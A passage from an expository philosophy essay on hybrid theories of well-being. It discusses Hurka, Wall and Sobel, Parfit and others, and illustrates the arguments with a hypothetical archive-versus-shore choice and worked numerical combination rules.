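Two years earlier, Hurka had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. His targets were Parfit's suggestion, Kagan's theory and Susan Wolf's account of meaning in life, which Wolf says arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Each of these seems to combine something subjective with something objective. Hurka argues that they really combine two objective things:

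1. A pleasure can merely accompany a good, or it can be a pleasure *in* that good.
2. Only a pleasure in the good adds to the value of the whole, so enjoying chocolate while you read a poem doesn't count.
3. So the fact that something is a pleasure is not what makes it contribute, because enjoying chocolate is a pleasure too.
4. Taking pleasure in the activity it accompanies isn't enough either. Someone who enjoys counting grass takes pleasure in exactly what he is doing, but these theorists find no special value in that.
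5. What makes a pleasure contribute is that it *fits* its object, because the object merits a positive response.
6. Whether an attitude fits its object doesn't depend on the person's having any further attitude.
7. So fittingness is an objective property, and the valuable whole joins one objective element to another.

The sixth step is easy to accept, because if you enjoy a good poem, your enjoyment fits the poem whether or not you are glad to be enjoying it. Hurka adds that having fitting attitudes toward good and bad things is an attractive account of moral virtue, which is already a common item on objective lists. The argument also undermines Parfit's remark that hedonists saw half of the truth. Hedonists valued pleasures for being pleasant, and if the argument works, pleasantness isn't the feature that matters to the whole.

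So far the argument shows at most that a pleasure has to fit its object. A fitting attitude might also have to be pleasant. To test this, Hurka considers attitudes that fit their objects but are unpleasant. Pain at an innocent person's suffering is one example. There are similar cases within a single life, such as pain at having held false beliefs or shame at a malicious desire. Perhaps the combination of shame and malice has some extra value, even if the badness of the malice makes this hard to notice. If so, the extra value depends only on fittingness, and the fitting response just happens to be pleasant in the familiar cases.

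A hybrid theorist can deny that the unpleasant cases have any extra value and hold that an attitude contributes only if it is both fitting and pleasant. Hurka labels this version "(subjective + objective)-objective" and grants that it partly escapes his conclusion, but he sees no good reason to hold it. A fitting response is connected closely enough to its object to explain why the two together might be worth more than they are apart. But the pleasantness of enjoying a poem has no special connection with the poem, since enjoying chocolate is pleasant too. He thinks that anyone who wants pleasantness to count should list pleasure as a separate good, which would also explain why a fitting joy is better to have than a fitting shame.

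The unpleasant cases seem to be the weakest part of the argument, at least if it is about well-being. Suppose Ruth discovers at the end of her archive year that she has misread a whole decade of tide records, and she is mortified. Now suppose she makes the same mistake but shrugs it off. We might admire her more for being mortified, but a friend who wanted only what was best for her would probably hope she shrugged it off. If that is right, a fitting attitude isn't always a benefit, and the version that requires pleasantness too is more attractive than Hurka allows.

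Rejecting those cases doesn't give preferences any authority, though. The version that partly escapes Hurka's argument still fails Wall and Sobel's test, because it counts only pleasures that fit their objects. Ruth's delight in green glass doesn't benefit her on either version.

Hurka also concludes that we may not need to give the combination a special value. Aristotle presumably took pleasure in what he believed was his knowledge of the laws of motion, although his beliefs were largely false. If a benefit requires both knowledge and pleasure in it, his pleasure was worth nothing. But it was the same attitude that a better physicist would have toward real knowledge, and Hurka thinks it was significantly good by itself. He thinks real knowledge is good by itself too. If so, someone who doesn't care about her knowledge lacks the good of taking pleasure in it, and Aristotle lacked the good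 of knowledge. We could then explain at least much of what is missing in each case without saying that the two goods are worth more together.

### What an objective theory gains by counting love

An objective list theorist can therefore add loving good things for what is good about them to her list. Wall and Sobel point out that this lets her answer much of the alienation objection. On this view, the woman who is healthy, learned and loved but indifferent to all of it lacks something important. If the theorist also says that other goods are worth little or nothing to someone who doesn't love them, then nobody who is indifferent to everything in her life can be very well off, as the critics wanted. This reply also covers knowledge, unlike the reply that friendship already involves caring about somebody. Ruth's list of dredging dates would do her little or no good as long as she didn't care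 about it.

A theorist who counts only warranted love concedes nothing to subjectivism. Theorists can include much of a person's psychology in this way and still be completely objectivist.

A critic might doubt that warranted love benefits the person who has it, as opposed to making her life better in some other sense. Wall and Sobel answer that someone who cared about a friend for the friend's own sake would prefer her to love something worthwhile rather than worthless. This answer is plausible, but they accept that it won't persuade a committed subjectivist.

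This reply doesn't address another kind of alienation. Ruth wants the archive year, but only mildly. The theorist can agree that the year would be better for somebody keener on harbours. But she can't count Ruth's much stronger love of sea glass against it, because nothing about sea glass warrants that love. The recommendation appeals to Ruth a little, but she could still complain that what she loves most makes no difference to it.

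### Matters of taste

Warrantless attitudes seem to matter most clearly in small cases. *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* (Sobel 1997) describes a reasonable objectivist who thinks that living in a seriously unequal relationship is bad for you whatever your attitude to it, but who accepts that your preferences settle which flavour of ice cream is better for you. It is hard to imagine a sensible objectivist disagreeing about the ice cream. If you prefer pistachio and get it, you are slightly better off than you would have been with vanilla, and warranted love can't explain why, because pistachio doesn't merit a warmer response than vanilla.

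Sobel (2019) defends the "Modest Claim" that what we favour in matters of mere taste carries at least some weight, both in what we have reason to do and in what benefits us. He called it modest because he did not expect many people to dispute it. Some do, because they think that when someone eats a flavour of ice cream they prefer, the benefit comes from the pleasure and not from the preference. In *Pain for Objectivists* (2005), Sobel considers attempts by T. M. Scanlon and Parfit to explain our reasons in matters of taste by appealing to pleasure and pain instead of desire, and concludes that neither attempt is yet a plausible rival to a desire-based explanation.

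Whether an appeal to pleasure helps the objectivist depends on what pleasure is. If a pleasure is just a sensation that you like for its own sake, the liking is itself a warrantless attitude, so the explanation still relies on the kind of attitude it was supposed to replace. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling that is good for people whether or not they like it, the objectivist has an explanation that doesn't rely on such attitudes.

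*Attitudinal Pleasure and Normative Stance-Independence* (2016), a blog post replying to Sobel, suggests that the objectivist doesn't need to choose. Even if nobody could have the feeling of pleasure without liking something, the feeling, rather than the liking, might still make pleasure good. The post compares pleasure with knowledge, which is or involves a state of mind. If knowledge is valuable in itself, nobody would infer from its being mental that its value depends on our attitudes.

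To test this suggestion, we would need a case in which someone gets exactly the feeling that you get from pistachio but doesn't like it at all. If the feeling seems to do her no good, this supports Sobel. But a defender of the post could say that we can't imagine such a person, because the feeling already involves the liking. If so, the two explanations have the same implications in every case, and we can't use examples to decide between them.

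How we should classify some theories depends on what pleasure is. Lauinger lists pleasure as a basic good and thinks it benefits people when they desire it. If pleasure is a sensation that someone likes without warrant, then he gives some authority to attitudes that lack warrant, though it may not look that way. He gives them none if pleasure is instead a feeling with objective value of its own.

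### The objection that combinations are what benefit us

Objectivists have a more general reply to examples about taste. They can say that the combination of having the sensation *and* liking it is good for you, rather than the ice cream or the sensation alone. This combination is good for you objectively, because you don't need a further favourable attitude toward it for it to be good for you, although one of its parts is an attitude.

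Wall and Sobel call this the appropriation objection, because it would let objectivists claim the subjectivist's best examples. They trace it to Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, which develops an objective list theory meant to capture one of the main motivations for desire theories.

If the objection works, it applies to far more than ice cream. Suppose Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) distinguishes two things a desire theorist could say when Evangeline meets him. On the *object view*, the meeting itself is good for her because she wants it. On the *combo view*, which Heathwood has defended, what is good for her is the combination of her wanting the meeting and its taking place.

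Van Weelden argues that the combo view makes the desire theory objective, on either of two common ideas of what makes a theory subjective. One idea is that people can make things good for themselves by caring about them. On the combo view, Evangeline doesn't make the meeting good for her by caring about it, and the combination would be good for her whatever she thought of it. The other idea is that nothing can be good for you unless you have a favourable attitude toward it, and Evangeline may have no such attitude toward the combination.

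A combo theorist might respond that the combination is good for her only if she also wants her desires to be satisfied. But we can then ask why it is good for her to satisfy *that* desire. If the answer is that she has a still higher desire, we can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end. Van Weelden calls the whole difficulty "creeping objectivism". If the desire theory is really an objective list with one item on it, it becomes hard to name a theory that isn't an objective list theory.

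Van Weelden concludes that desire theorists should hold the object view. Some resist it because they think a thing's value in itself can depend only on its intrinsic features, and Evangeline's wanting the meeting isn't one of them. Van Weelden replies that being good *for* someone always involves some relation to that person, so it shouldn't surprise us that her attitudes can make a difference. This seems right, since an objectivist also has to explain why a piece of knowledge is good for the person who has it and not for her neighbour.

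Wall and Sobel's first answer to the objection is that subjectivists have never had to rely on attitudes toward other attitudes. A baby probably has no view about whether it is good to like milk, but its liking can still make the taste of milk good for it.

Their second answer is that in these cases the object contributes nothing of its own. If Roger Federer would win a doubles tournament with any partner, and his actual partner would have lost with anybody else, it would be silly for the partner to claim half the credit. One might object that a desire can't benefit you without its object, whereas Federer seems to be doing everything. So Wall and Sobel change the example. If you know that someone got something she wanted, and that it was within whatever limits the theory sets, you can tell that she has benefited without knowing what it was, but you can't tell if you know only what happened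 and not what she wanted.

Third, they imagine someone who holds that we benefit from all and only our satisfied desires, but adds that the combinations are what benefit us. If the objection is sound, this person is a complete objectivist, which is an odd way to describe her. Wall and Sobel also think that subjectivists explain the examples better. A subjectivist can say that the taste is good for you because you like it. An objectivist has to accept many unexplained cases in which a worthless object and an attitude that nothing calls for combine to make something objectively valuable. They returned to the dispute in a later chapter, *The objectivist attempt to appropriate subjective value* (2023).

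The third of these answers is weaker than the others, because it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Van Weelden that the combo view really is objective and that this is what is wrong with it.

The second has a problem with the comparison between pleasure and knowledge. If you know that someone's well-founded belief amounts to knowledge, you can tell that she has something of value without knowing what the belief is about, but if you know only that a certain fact obtains, you can't tell whether she knows anything. So the belief seems to be in Federer's position, and the fact in his partner's. But it would be strange to conclude that her belief confers value on the fact, or that the value of knowledge is subjective.

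The two cases differ because a belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the facts, whereas there is nothing that Ruth's liking for green glass has to match. This isn't the difference that the tennis example brings out. So to show that her liking confers value, Wall and Sobel have to rely on the claim that it is warrantless, not on how easily we could replace its object. Once we accept that claim, it matters much less whether we say that the glass benefits her or that the glass together with her liking does.

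Van Weelden grants that the two views can also agree about how well off each person is, but thinks a theory should explain *why* people are well off too. To show this, he imagines a theory on which what is good for you is whatever William Shatner wants for you, and supposes that Shatner wants everyone to have what they themselves want. This theory would match a desire theory on how well off each person is, but it would still be absurd.

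### Drawing the line between subjective and objective theories

The usual definitions of "subjective" don't refer to warrant. In the 1997 article, Sobel pointed out that L. W. Sumner had used two definitions as if they were one. By the first, a theory is subjective if well-being depends at least partly on the person's attitudes. By the second, it is subjective if nothing can benefit a person unless she has a favourable attitude toward it. The reasonable objectivist who makes an exception for ice cream holds a subjective theory by the first definition and an objective theory by the second.

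Neither definition matches the test about warrantless attitudes:

| Theory | Does well-being depend partly on attitudes? | Does every benefit require a favouring attitude? | Can a warrantless attitude ground a benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire theory (object view) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enjoying the good, with both parts required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Objective goods, with a bonus for warranted love | Yes | No | No |
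| Objective goods, with preferences deciding matters of taste | Yes | No | Yes |

The second definition also has a surprising consequence if we extend it to preferences between options. The extension is natural because, as Sobel notes, a theory of well-being has to determine which of two options is *better* for someone. The requirement would then be that one option can be better for you than another only if you prefer it. If Ruth prefers the shore year, the archive year can't be better for her. Her attitude was supposed to be necessary but not sufficient, yet her preference now guarantees that the shore year is at least as good. Most people who require both enjoyment and objective value would want to say that the archive year could be better for her, so they can't extend the requirement in this way.

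In their 2025 article on the distinction, Wall and Sobel defend what they call the Revised Euthyphronic View. The name comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question about well-being divides desire theorists from objective list theorists, but it needs revising to account for warranted love. A reader may benefit from a good poem partly because she loves it, yet her love counts only because the poem deserves it. The revised view therefore classifies a theory by what it says about warrantless attitudes.

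Wall and Sobel argue that the choice of definition matters to more than labels, because it changes how much force the classic objections have. If an objective theory is defined as one on which things can benefit you without your caring about them, every objective theory is open to the alienation objection. If it is defined as one on which warrantless attitudes can't ground benefits, some objective theories can avoid most of that objection. The complaint that desire theories are arbitrary, which the example of the grass counter is meant to illustrate, applies only to theories that let warrantless attitudes ground benefits. Wall and Sobel also reject the sceptical claim that the distinction is incoherent.

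Their test is easy to pass, because a theorist passes if she thinks that preferring pistachio makes pistachio very slightly better for you, even if she thinks preferences make no difference to how good anything else is for you. Such a view would hardly make satisfied preferences central to a good life. She might agree that Ruth's fondness for green makes each piece of green glass a little better for Ruth, and still think that a year of collecting it would do Ruth almost no good.

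## Letting preferences and objective goods each count alone

Wall and Sobel defend a theory on which preferences do a great deal more than settle matters of taste. They call it a robust hybrid, meaning that neither attitudes nor objective values have only a minor or subordinate part in it. It combines two claims:

- Getting something you want or like benefits you, even if nothing about it merits your attitude, as long as you have an accurate idea of what it is like and your attitude doesn't conflict with objective values.
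- Some objective goods benefit you even if you neither want nor enjoy them.

On this theory, Ruth gains something from collecting sea glass because she loves it, and she may also gain something from knowing about the harbour, even if she doesn't care about having that knowledge. If joint necessity were true, she would gain nothing in either case. Wall and Sobel are writing for people who already believe there are objective goods, and they don't argue for that belief. They think these people give preferences too little authority.

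The condition about conflict needs interpretation. Ruth can't spend the same year at the shore and in the archive, so in one sense her desire for sea glass conflicts with the value of knowledge. But if that were enough to disqualify a desire, hardly any idle want would count, because there is nearly always something more worthwhile to do. Wall and Sobel seem to have in mind desires for things that are objectively bad, such as a desire to humiliate a rival. They treat the time that worthless projects take up as a separate drawback. They leave open whether a desire that does conflict with an objective value counts for nothing, counts for less than usual, or counts but is always outweighed by that value.

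### From likings to desires

The case for letting wants count alone starts from a concession Parfit made in *On What Matters* (2011), where he argued that our desires never give us reasons for action. You may want money because you want a boat, and want a boat because you want to sail, but eventually you reach something you want for no further reason. Parfit thought a desire like that couldn't give you a reason to do anything, so theories that derive our reasons from our desires are "built on sand".

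However, Parfit made an exception for *likings*, the attitudes that make our present sensations pleasant or unpleasant. On his view, being in pain is bad because you dislike the sensation, not because the sensation is bad in itself. You have no reason to dislike it, but since you do, you have a reason to get rid of it. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, points out that likings are just as arbitrary as the desires Parfit dismissed. So Parfit can't reject desires merely because no reason supports them.

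Parfit tried to show that likings are not desires. He contrasted disliking a sensation with wanting not to have a sensation you dislike. You can't fulfil a dislike, but you can fulfil the want, either by losing the sensation or by ceasing to mind it. You can want to avoid next week's pain, whereas you can only dislike a pain while you are feeling it. And you have reasons to want not to be in pain, but none to dislike the sensation.

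Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, replies that this shows only that likings differ from one particular kind of desire. You can't fulfil a desire to smell a flower by losing the desire, but it is still a desire. Some desires may also be only for what we are experiencing now, and likings could be among them. Parfit also said that likings can make our conscious states good or bad and desires can't, but that is what is in dispute.

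Even if likings aren't desires, we need to know why they have an authority that desires lack. The best explanation Wall and Sobel can find on Parfit's behalf has two parts. When you like a taste, you are tasting it, so you can't be wrong about what it is like. Since there are no objective reasons for or against liking a taste, your liking also can't conflict with any. Many desires fail one of these conditions. Someone may want to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, and someone else may want to be cruel. But plenty of desires meet both. Ruth knows what a year of collecting sea glass would be like, and there is nothing bad about collecting it. If accurate information and the absence of conflict with objective reasons explain why likings count, her desire should count too.

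Parfit's concession was about reasons, so Wall and Sobel need one more small step to reach a conclusion about well-being. If your choice of whisky affects nobody else, and you have a reason to choose the one you like, the natural explanation is that drinking it would be better for you.

An opponent might object that accurate information and the absence of conflict only stop an attitude from being disqualified. Similarly, we believe a witness only if she is sober and unbiased, but her testimony is useful because she saw the accident. A liking might benefit you because it makes an experience pleasant, which a desire for something outside your experience doesn't do. Wall and Sobel answer that, on the view of pleasure they share with Parfit, a pleasant sensation is just one that you like for how it feels. It then seems arbitrary to say that we benefit from sensations we favour but never from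 other things we favour. The opponent could insist that only experiences can benefit us by being liked, but Parfit gave no argument for this, and anyone who thinks that knowledge is good for us in itself accepts that some benefits are not experiences.

The argument doesn't show which attitudes count. Pallies, who thinks that things benefit us if we are disposed to take pleasure in them, can accept nearly all of it. Taking pleasure in sea glass, like wanting it, is a warrantless attitude toward something other than a sensation. The difference between wanting and taking pleasure matters for people like the icicle fanatic, who wants to knock down icicles but gets no pleasure from it. Wall and Sobel speak only of favouring attitudes "of the relevant sort", so someone could adopt their theory and still say that the fanatic gains nothing.

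One could also reject the starting point, that nothing merits our likings. Tanyi (2010), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, defends the view that all desires rest on reasons and pass them on without adding any, and argues that likings of sensations are no exception. To make this plausible, one would have to name a reason to love the taste of Lagavulin, an Islay whisky, that someone who dislikes the same taste has missed.

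*Hedonism vs Qualia Preferentism* (2009), a blog post about Parfit's view, describes a more troublesome case. An aesthete loves opera and detests Britney Spears. A mad scientist offers to rewire his tastes so that he would enjoy listening to her for hours, and he finds the prospect abhorrent. If there are never reasons for or against a liking, he seems unreasonable. If we think he has a point, perhaps some likings are better than others. Parfit could distinguish liking the sounds from admiring the music, and say that there can be reasons for or against only the admiration. This would leave fewer pure likings than one might have thought, but it would still leave some, such as a taste for a different whisky, which the aesthete would not similarly object to acquiring.

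### The "All or Nothing" argument

Parfit had another argument against desires, which he called "All or Nothing". It goes roughly like this:

1. Either all the desires that survive informed and careful deliberation give us reasons, or none of them do.
2. After such deliberation, someone could still want to be in agony in the future, and this desire would give him no reason to bring the agony about.
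3. So no desires give us reasons.

Wall and Sobel think Parfit isn't entitled to step 1. A pure subjectivist has to accept it, because she thinks desires give us reasons whatever they are desires for. If step 1 has absurd consequences, that is a good argument against pure subjectivism. But it doesn't follow that desires never give us reasons, because someone who also believes in objective values can say those values prevent some desires, but not others, from giving us reasons.

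*On What Matters* also prompted *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism*, an essay that independently calls Parfit's choice a false dilemma. In its main example, Mary wants to run a marathon for its own sake, not for health or pleasure, and Clyde wants to climb a mountain for its own sake. An objectivist has to say that Mary also has a reason to climb the mountain if both activities are good, and that she has no reason to run if neither is. The essay treats both results as implausible. But an objectivist can reply that Mary has *some* reason to climb a mountain, which she may ignore because she has better things to do, and that finishing a marathon is a real achievement. Such replies are harder to give for one of Sobel's examples, a preference for flannel pyjamas over cotton ones.

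Sobel also explains why examples like agony shouldn't change our minds about matters of taste. It would be objectionably arbitrary if God could make torture right by liking it, because we are already sure that torture is wrong whoever likes it. Many people are also sure that we should avoid agony and that counting grass is pointless. But suppose a friend asks which dessert to bring to dinner, and you say you like salted caramel. It would be very strange for the friend to reply that your taste is arbitrary and so gives no reason to bring that flavour, because we don't think there is a right answer here that your taste might fail to match.

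The example of agony fits Wall and Sobel's theory less well than they suggest. They share Parfit's account of pain, on which agony is bad because the person who feels it intensely dislikes the sensation, though nothing about the sensation merits that dislike. The badness of agony is therefore not an objective value in their sense, so a desire for future agony doesn't conflict with one, and their condition doesn't exclude that desire.

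They could reply that the desire counts a little and the later dislike counts far more. This gives the right overall verdict, but it rejects step 2 instead of step 1. They could also use Sobel's earlier principle that if you will have a reason to get something later, you have a reason now to help bring it about. Your future dislike of agony then gives you a reason to avoid it today, whatever you want today. But a pure subjectivist can say the same, which was Sobel's point. A case about cruelty would be a better example of an objective value cancelling a desire.

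### Pleasures and projects with no value

Wall and Sobel support their conclusion about wants by comparing two lives that contain the same objective goods, enjoyed equally. One life also contains a sizeable amount of pleasure in things that are neither good nor bad. Wall and Sobel think this life is clearly better for the person living it. In practice such pleasures may distract people from better things, but in this comparison the objective goods are the same.

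This is a larger version of Hooker's case of Ajay and his nightly drink, and it raises the same problem for joint necessity. Someone who accepts joint necessity might reply that pleasure is an objective good. Wall and Sobel then ask about a person who doesn't want the pleasure he is getting. If it benefits him anyway, a favouring attitude isn't necessary. If it doesn't, they find it mysterious that pleasure would be an objective good but benefit people only when they want it. This wouldn't trouble Lauinger, who thinks that *every* objective good is good for you only when you want it.

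Wall and Sobel are more hesitant about the grass counter, because it is hard to understand what he sees in counting. Still, they think someone advising him for his own sake would not be indifferent between his counting grass without caring about it and his counting it because he wants to or likes to. This is easy to accept if he likes counting, since most of us would rather see a friend enjoy himself. If he merely wants to count and gets nothing from it, the adviser might well be indifferent. In either case, the comparison shows at most that his attitude makes some difference. It doesn't show that he has a good reason to take up counting, and they don't claim that he does.

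### Goods that benefit people who don't care about them

Wall and Sobel's main example of an objective good that counts alone is playing the violin. A reluctant player can sharpen her aesthetic appreciation, develop her talents and, if she is good enough, achieve something significant. They think these things benefit her even if she does not enjoy playing and thinks it is a waste of time. They agree that she would benefit more if she enjoyed it, and that someone who sees no point in the violin will probably practise half-heartedly and achieve less.

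Wall and Sobel argue that the talent and the achievement belong to her even if she doesn't care about them, and that this is enough to explain why they improve her life and not her neighbour's.

They also imagine a child whose parents make her do things she doesn't love. They think worthwhile activities are better for her than completely valueless ones, even if she never comes to appreciate them.

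People who think that nothing can benefit you unless you favour it have several possible answers. They can say that playing the violin improves a person's character, career or prospects, and that we have those improvements in mind. They can use Kagan's distinction and say that the violinist's life is richer although the violinist is no better off. They can also point out that aesthetic appreciation involves a favouring attitude, because it is hard to appreciate music more finely without liking any of it. If we leave appreciation out of the example, only skill and achievement remain, and we may admire those without thinking they do the player any good.

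The example of the child is harder to answer because she dislikes both activities equally, so we can't explain the difference by saying that one makes her less happy. But when we imagine parents choosing for her, we tend to think about how likely she is to be grateful later. Wall and Sobel stipulate that she never will be, but real parents can't know this, and it would be sensible for them to choose the violin lessons in case she comes to love them. Without that possibility, the lessons still seem better for her, but probably not much better.

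Wall and Sobel acknowledge that this is a substantial claim, which doesn't follow merely from there being objective goods. Someone could accept what they say about whisky and sea glass but reject what they say about the violin. On this view, some things would be good for people simply because they want them, but objective goods would benefit only those who care about them. The view would avoid the alienation objection, but it would imply that what the child's parents make her do makes no difference to her well-being.

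### Two requirements of resonance

Philosophers who reject the violin example often do so because they think that what is good for us must resonate with us. Wall and Sobel think that people have run together two different requirements:

- **The Benefit Constraint:** nothing benefits you in itself unless you favour it for its own sake, at least under suitable conditions.
- **The Betterness Constraint:** if, after suitable deliberation, you value one thing more than another for its own sake, the other can't contribute more to your well-being in itself.

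Philosophers usually discuss only the Benefit Constraint, but the Betterness Constraint seems just as attractive. If it is alienating to hear that something you don't care about is good for you, it also seems alienating to hear that something you care about less is better for you than something you care about more.

Anyone who wants objective goods to matter much has to reject the Betterness Constraint. It implies that the archive year can't be better for Ruth if she prefers the shore even slightly, so objective goods would only break ties between options she ranks equally.

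Wall and Sobel argue that if we give up the Betterness Constraint for this reason, it is hard to see why we should hold on to the Benefit Constraint no matter what. Ruth loves sea glass and wants the archive year only mildly. Someone who accepts the Benefit Constraint but rejects the Betterness Constraint can tell her that the archive would be much better for her, because she does want it a little, but denies that a good she doesn't want at all could benefit her even slightly. Yet the claim about the archive seems to depart further from what Ruth cares about than allowing that slight benefit would.

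This weakens the case for the Benefit Constraint without refuting it. Its defender can say that having some interest in a good matters in a way that having more does not, because some interest is enough to connect the good to the person. Ruth wants the archive year, even though she wants something else more, whereas she has no such connection to a good she doesn't want. Mark Schroeder has defended a similar view about reasons, on which your reasons must have some connection to your desires, but their strength need not match the strength of those desires.

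The Betterness Constraint still seems right when no objective good is at stake. Suppose you like both Lagavulin and another whisky, Talisker, but greatly prefer the taste of Lagavulin. It would be absurd to say that the taste of Talisker is much better for you, yet the Benefit Constraint doesn't rule this out, because you like both. Wall and Sobel conclude that where objective goods are absent, your preferences entirely settle how much better one option is for you than another. So the Benefit Constraint can't be all we mean by resonance. But the example doesn't show that the Benefit Constraint is false, since someone can accept both it and this restricted version of the Betterness Constraint.

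Resonance still matters on Wall and Sobel's theory. Some goods, such as friendship, may require it. It increases what we gain from other goods, and things with no objective value can't benefit us without it. Wall and Sobel think these facts explain much of why the Benefit Constraint seemed attractive.

### What makes a whole life good

If some goods can benefit a person who doesn't care about them, it seems that enough of them could add up to a good life for someone who is miserable, and that enough satisfied wants could add up to a good life for someone who does nothing worthwhile. Wall and Sobel try to prevent both results by adding a requirement on lives as wholes. They think something can benefit you if it is either wanted or objectively valuable, but a good life must be acceptable both in its objective goods and in how it is for the person living it.

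A life might fail because of misery. Imagine a woman who has knowledge, friends, achievements and virtue, and values all of them as they deserve, but is in terrible pain. Wall and Sobel think the pain could ruin her life however much objective good it contains. The pain may distract her from her friends and her work, but the main problem with her life is how it feels to her. The attitudes that ruin a life may also be warrantless. If you intensely disliked sensations that other people barely noticed, and couldn't escape them, your days could be agony even though nothing about the sensations merited your dislike. So warrantless attitudes can matter far more than a preference for pistachio would suggest.

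A life might also fail because it is debased. Wall and Sobel think that a deeply immoral and pointless life, with no connection to anything of objective value, can't be good for the person living it, no matter how much pleasure or satisfaction it contains. They also mention people in experience machines. This claim is much more controversial than what they say about misery, and they acknowledge that Heathwood has challenged it. Their description combines several faults, and the immorality may be a large part of why we judge the life bad. A cheerful grass counter who is kind to his neighbours isn't debased. If we still hesitate to call his life good, it may be because we wouldn't want it for ourselves, or because we think he could have done more with it.

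The requirement doesn't fully answer the alienation objection either, because someone with every objective good might feel little enjoyment or misery. Wall and Sobel have some sympathy for the view that her life isn't good, but accept that one could resist it, because with enough objective goods the lack of enjoyment might not matter. So their theory leaves open whether someone could have a good life that never engaged her.

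They admit that the idea of a good life is vague, and worry that it may vary between cultures. The idea also doesn't help much in comparing lives. Misery may keep two lives from being good, yet one can be much better than the other. Someone choosing between them needs to know how much misery each contains, and she can't learn that from the requirement.

### Goods with two components

In the examples so far, wants and objective values have mostly benefited people through different things, such as whisky and knowledge. But both can contribute to the value of a single good, as Wall and Sobel argue about friendship in *Hybrid Goods*. Ruth's friendship with the two people in the archive is a possible example. Being close to people who know and care about her may be objectively valuable, and perhaps she also loves their terrible puns, which don't merit any particular response. Someone who was just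 as fond of both friends but couldn't stand puns would benefit less from the same friendship, without failing to appreciate anything.

On this view, warranted and warrantless attitudes can be hard to tell apart in practice. If you ask Ruth why she likes spending time with her friends, she will probably mention their kindness and their puns together. A theorist who gives no authority to warrantless attitudes would count only her response to the kindness. A desire theorist would count both, but would say the kindness matters only because she favours it. Wall and Sobel can also count both, but they can say the kindness would have been worth something to her even if she had been slow to warm to it.

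Preferences may have an even larger role when people choose between objective goods. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have argued that many valuable things are incommensurable or "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other but they aren't exactly equal. Becoming a cellist and becoming a marine biologist might be like this for someone with both talents. If the two careers were exactly equal, a place in a slightly better orchestra would make the cello the better choice, but it doesn't seem to.

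As with Bach and Vermeer, nothing about the two careers calls for loving one more than the other, and Wall and Sobel think that the person's preference can then make one career better for her. If many valuable things are incommensurable, warrantless preferences will settle many of the most important choices people make, not only what they drink. Such preferences would then do much more than break exact ties, like the one in the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bundles of hay. *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* reports Chang's argument that if the reasons for each bundle are equally strong, merely feeling like taking one gives the ass a reason to take it.

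It is not obvious, though, how preferences can settle a choice between incommensurable careers. If joining a slightly better orchestra doesn't make a cellist's life better for her than a biologist's, it is unclear why the small benefit of getting what she slightly prefers would. So instead of just adding a little good to one side, preferences would have to determine directly which career is better for her, perhaps because nothing else is left to determine it. Someone who finds this mysterious could say instead that neither career is better for her and that she may reasonably choose the one she prefers.

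Incommensurability doesn't help much with Ruth's year, because almost nothing about collecting sea glass is objectively good. On the robust hybrid theory, she would benefit from either year, and her preference for the shore isn't decisive, because the goods of the archive also count. But Wall and Sobel give no rule for weighing how much she wants one year against how much is worthwhile in the other, so we can't use their theory to determine which year would be better for her.

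## Choosing a rule for combining the two, with worked numbers

If both wanting and worth count, we need a rule for combining them to decide which of Ruth's two years would be better for her. Philosophers who defend hybrid theories rarely state one, and the obvious candidates give different answers.

Let E be how much a person wants or enjoys something, and let G be how objectively good it is. E is zero if she has no attitude to it and negative if she dislikes it. G is zero if it is neither good nor bad and negative if it is bad. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity precisely, so the numbers here only illustrate what each rule implies.

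### Four simple rules

Suppose the shore year scores 8 for E and 1 for G, written (8,1), and the archive year scores (1,8). Ruth might also have a third option, a year assembling a display of old glass for the harbour museum. She likes it fairly well and would learn something from it, so it scores (4,4).

| Rule | Shore (8,1) | Archive (1,8) | Museum (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: E + G | 9 | 9 | 8 |
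| Product: E × G | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| The lesser of E and G | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Amplification: E + G + kEG, with k = 1/4 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The sum ranks the museum year last because it adds nothing for having both factors together. Taking the product or the lesser of the two factors ranks it first. Under amplification, the ranking depends on k, which sets how much extra value the combination adds. The museum year scores 8 + 16k and each of the others scores 9 + 8k, so the museum year ranks first when k is more than 1/8.

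All four rules treat E and G alike, so none of them ranks the shore or the archive above the other. If we had scored the archive (2,8), every rule would have ranked it above the shore. A theorist who offers Ruth advice on this basis is therefore relying heavily on a very small difference in how much she wants something.

The product and the lesser of the two factors are both numerical versions of joint necessity, since each is zero when either factor is zero. They differ in how much an improvement in one factor raises the result. If the archive year became ten times as worthwhile, its product would rise from 8 to 80, but the lesser factor would still be 1, because Ruth would want it no more than before.

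Bronski (2025), in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, reports that James Delaney reads Kagan's theory as multiplying the amount of pleasure by the size of the good. Pleasure in something neither good nor bad then has a value of zero. Examples might be pleasure in fame, or a pleasant tingle that isn't about anything. Delaney (2018), in *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being*, calls these harmless pleasures and finds it counterintuitive to deny that they improve a person's life.

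If we try to fix the product rule by giving harmless pleasures a tiny worth, say 0.01, then 10,000 units of such pleasure come to 100, about six times the value of the museum year. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, describes a man called Jerry who spends most of his life enjoying a practically worthless magazine. If the magazine has any worth and we multiply, enough enjoyment can make Jerry's life as good as we like. So the product rule undervalues pleasure in worthless things and may also greatly overvalue pleasure in things with almost no worth.

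Amplification fits what Woodard calls holism, the idea that how much one factor contributes depends on how much of the other is present. Each factor still counts on its own, since something that scores (8,0) is worth 8. But with k at 1/4, an extra unit of enjoyment adds 1 if its object is worthless and 3 if its object scores 8. Woodard graphs a toy theory with this shape to show that a holist need not accept joint necessity. Many other formulas would also fit, and Woodard doubts that anything so simple is right.

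### Zeros, negatives and separate items

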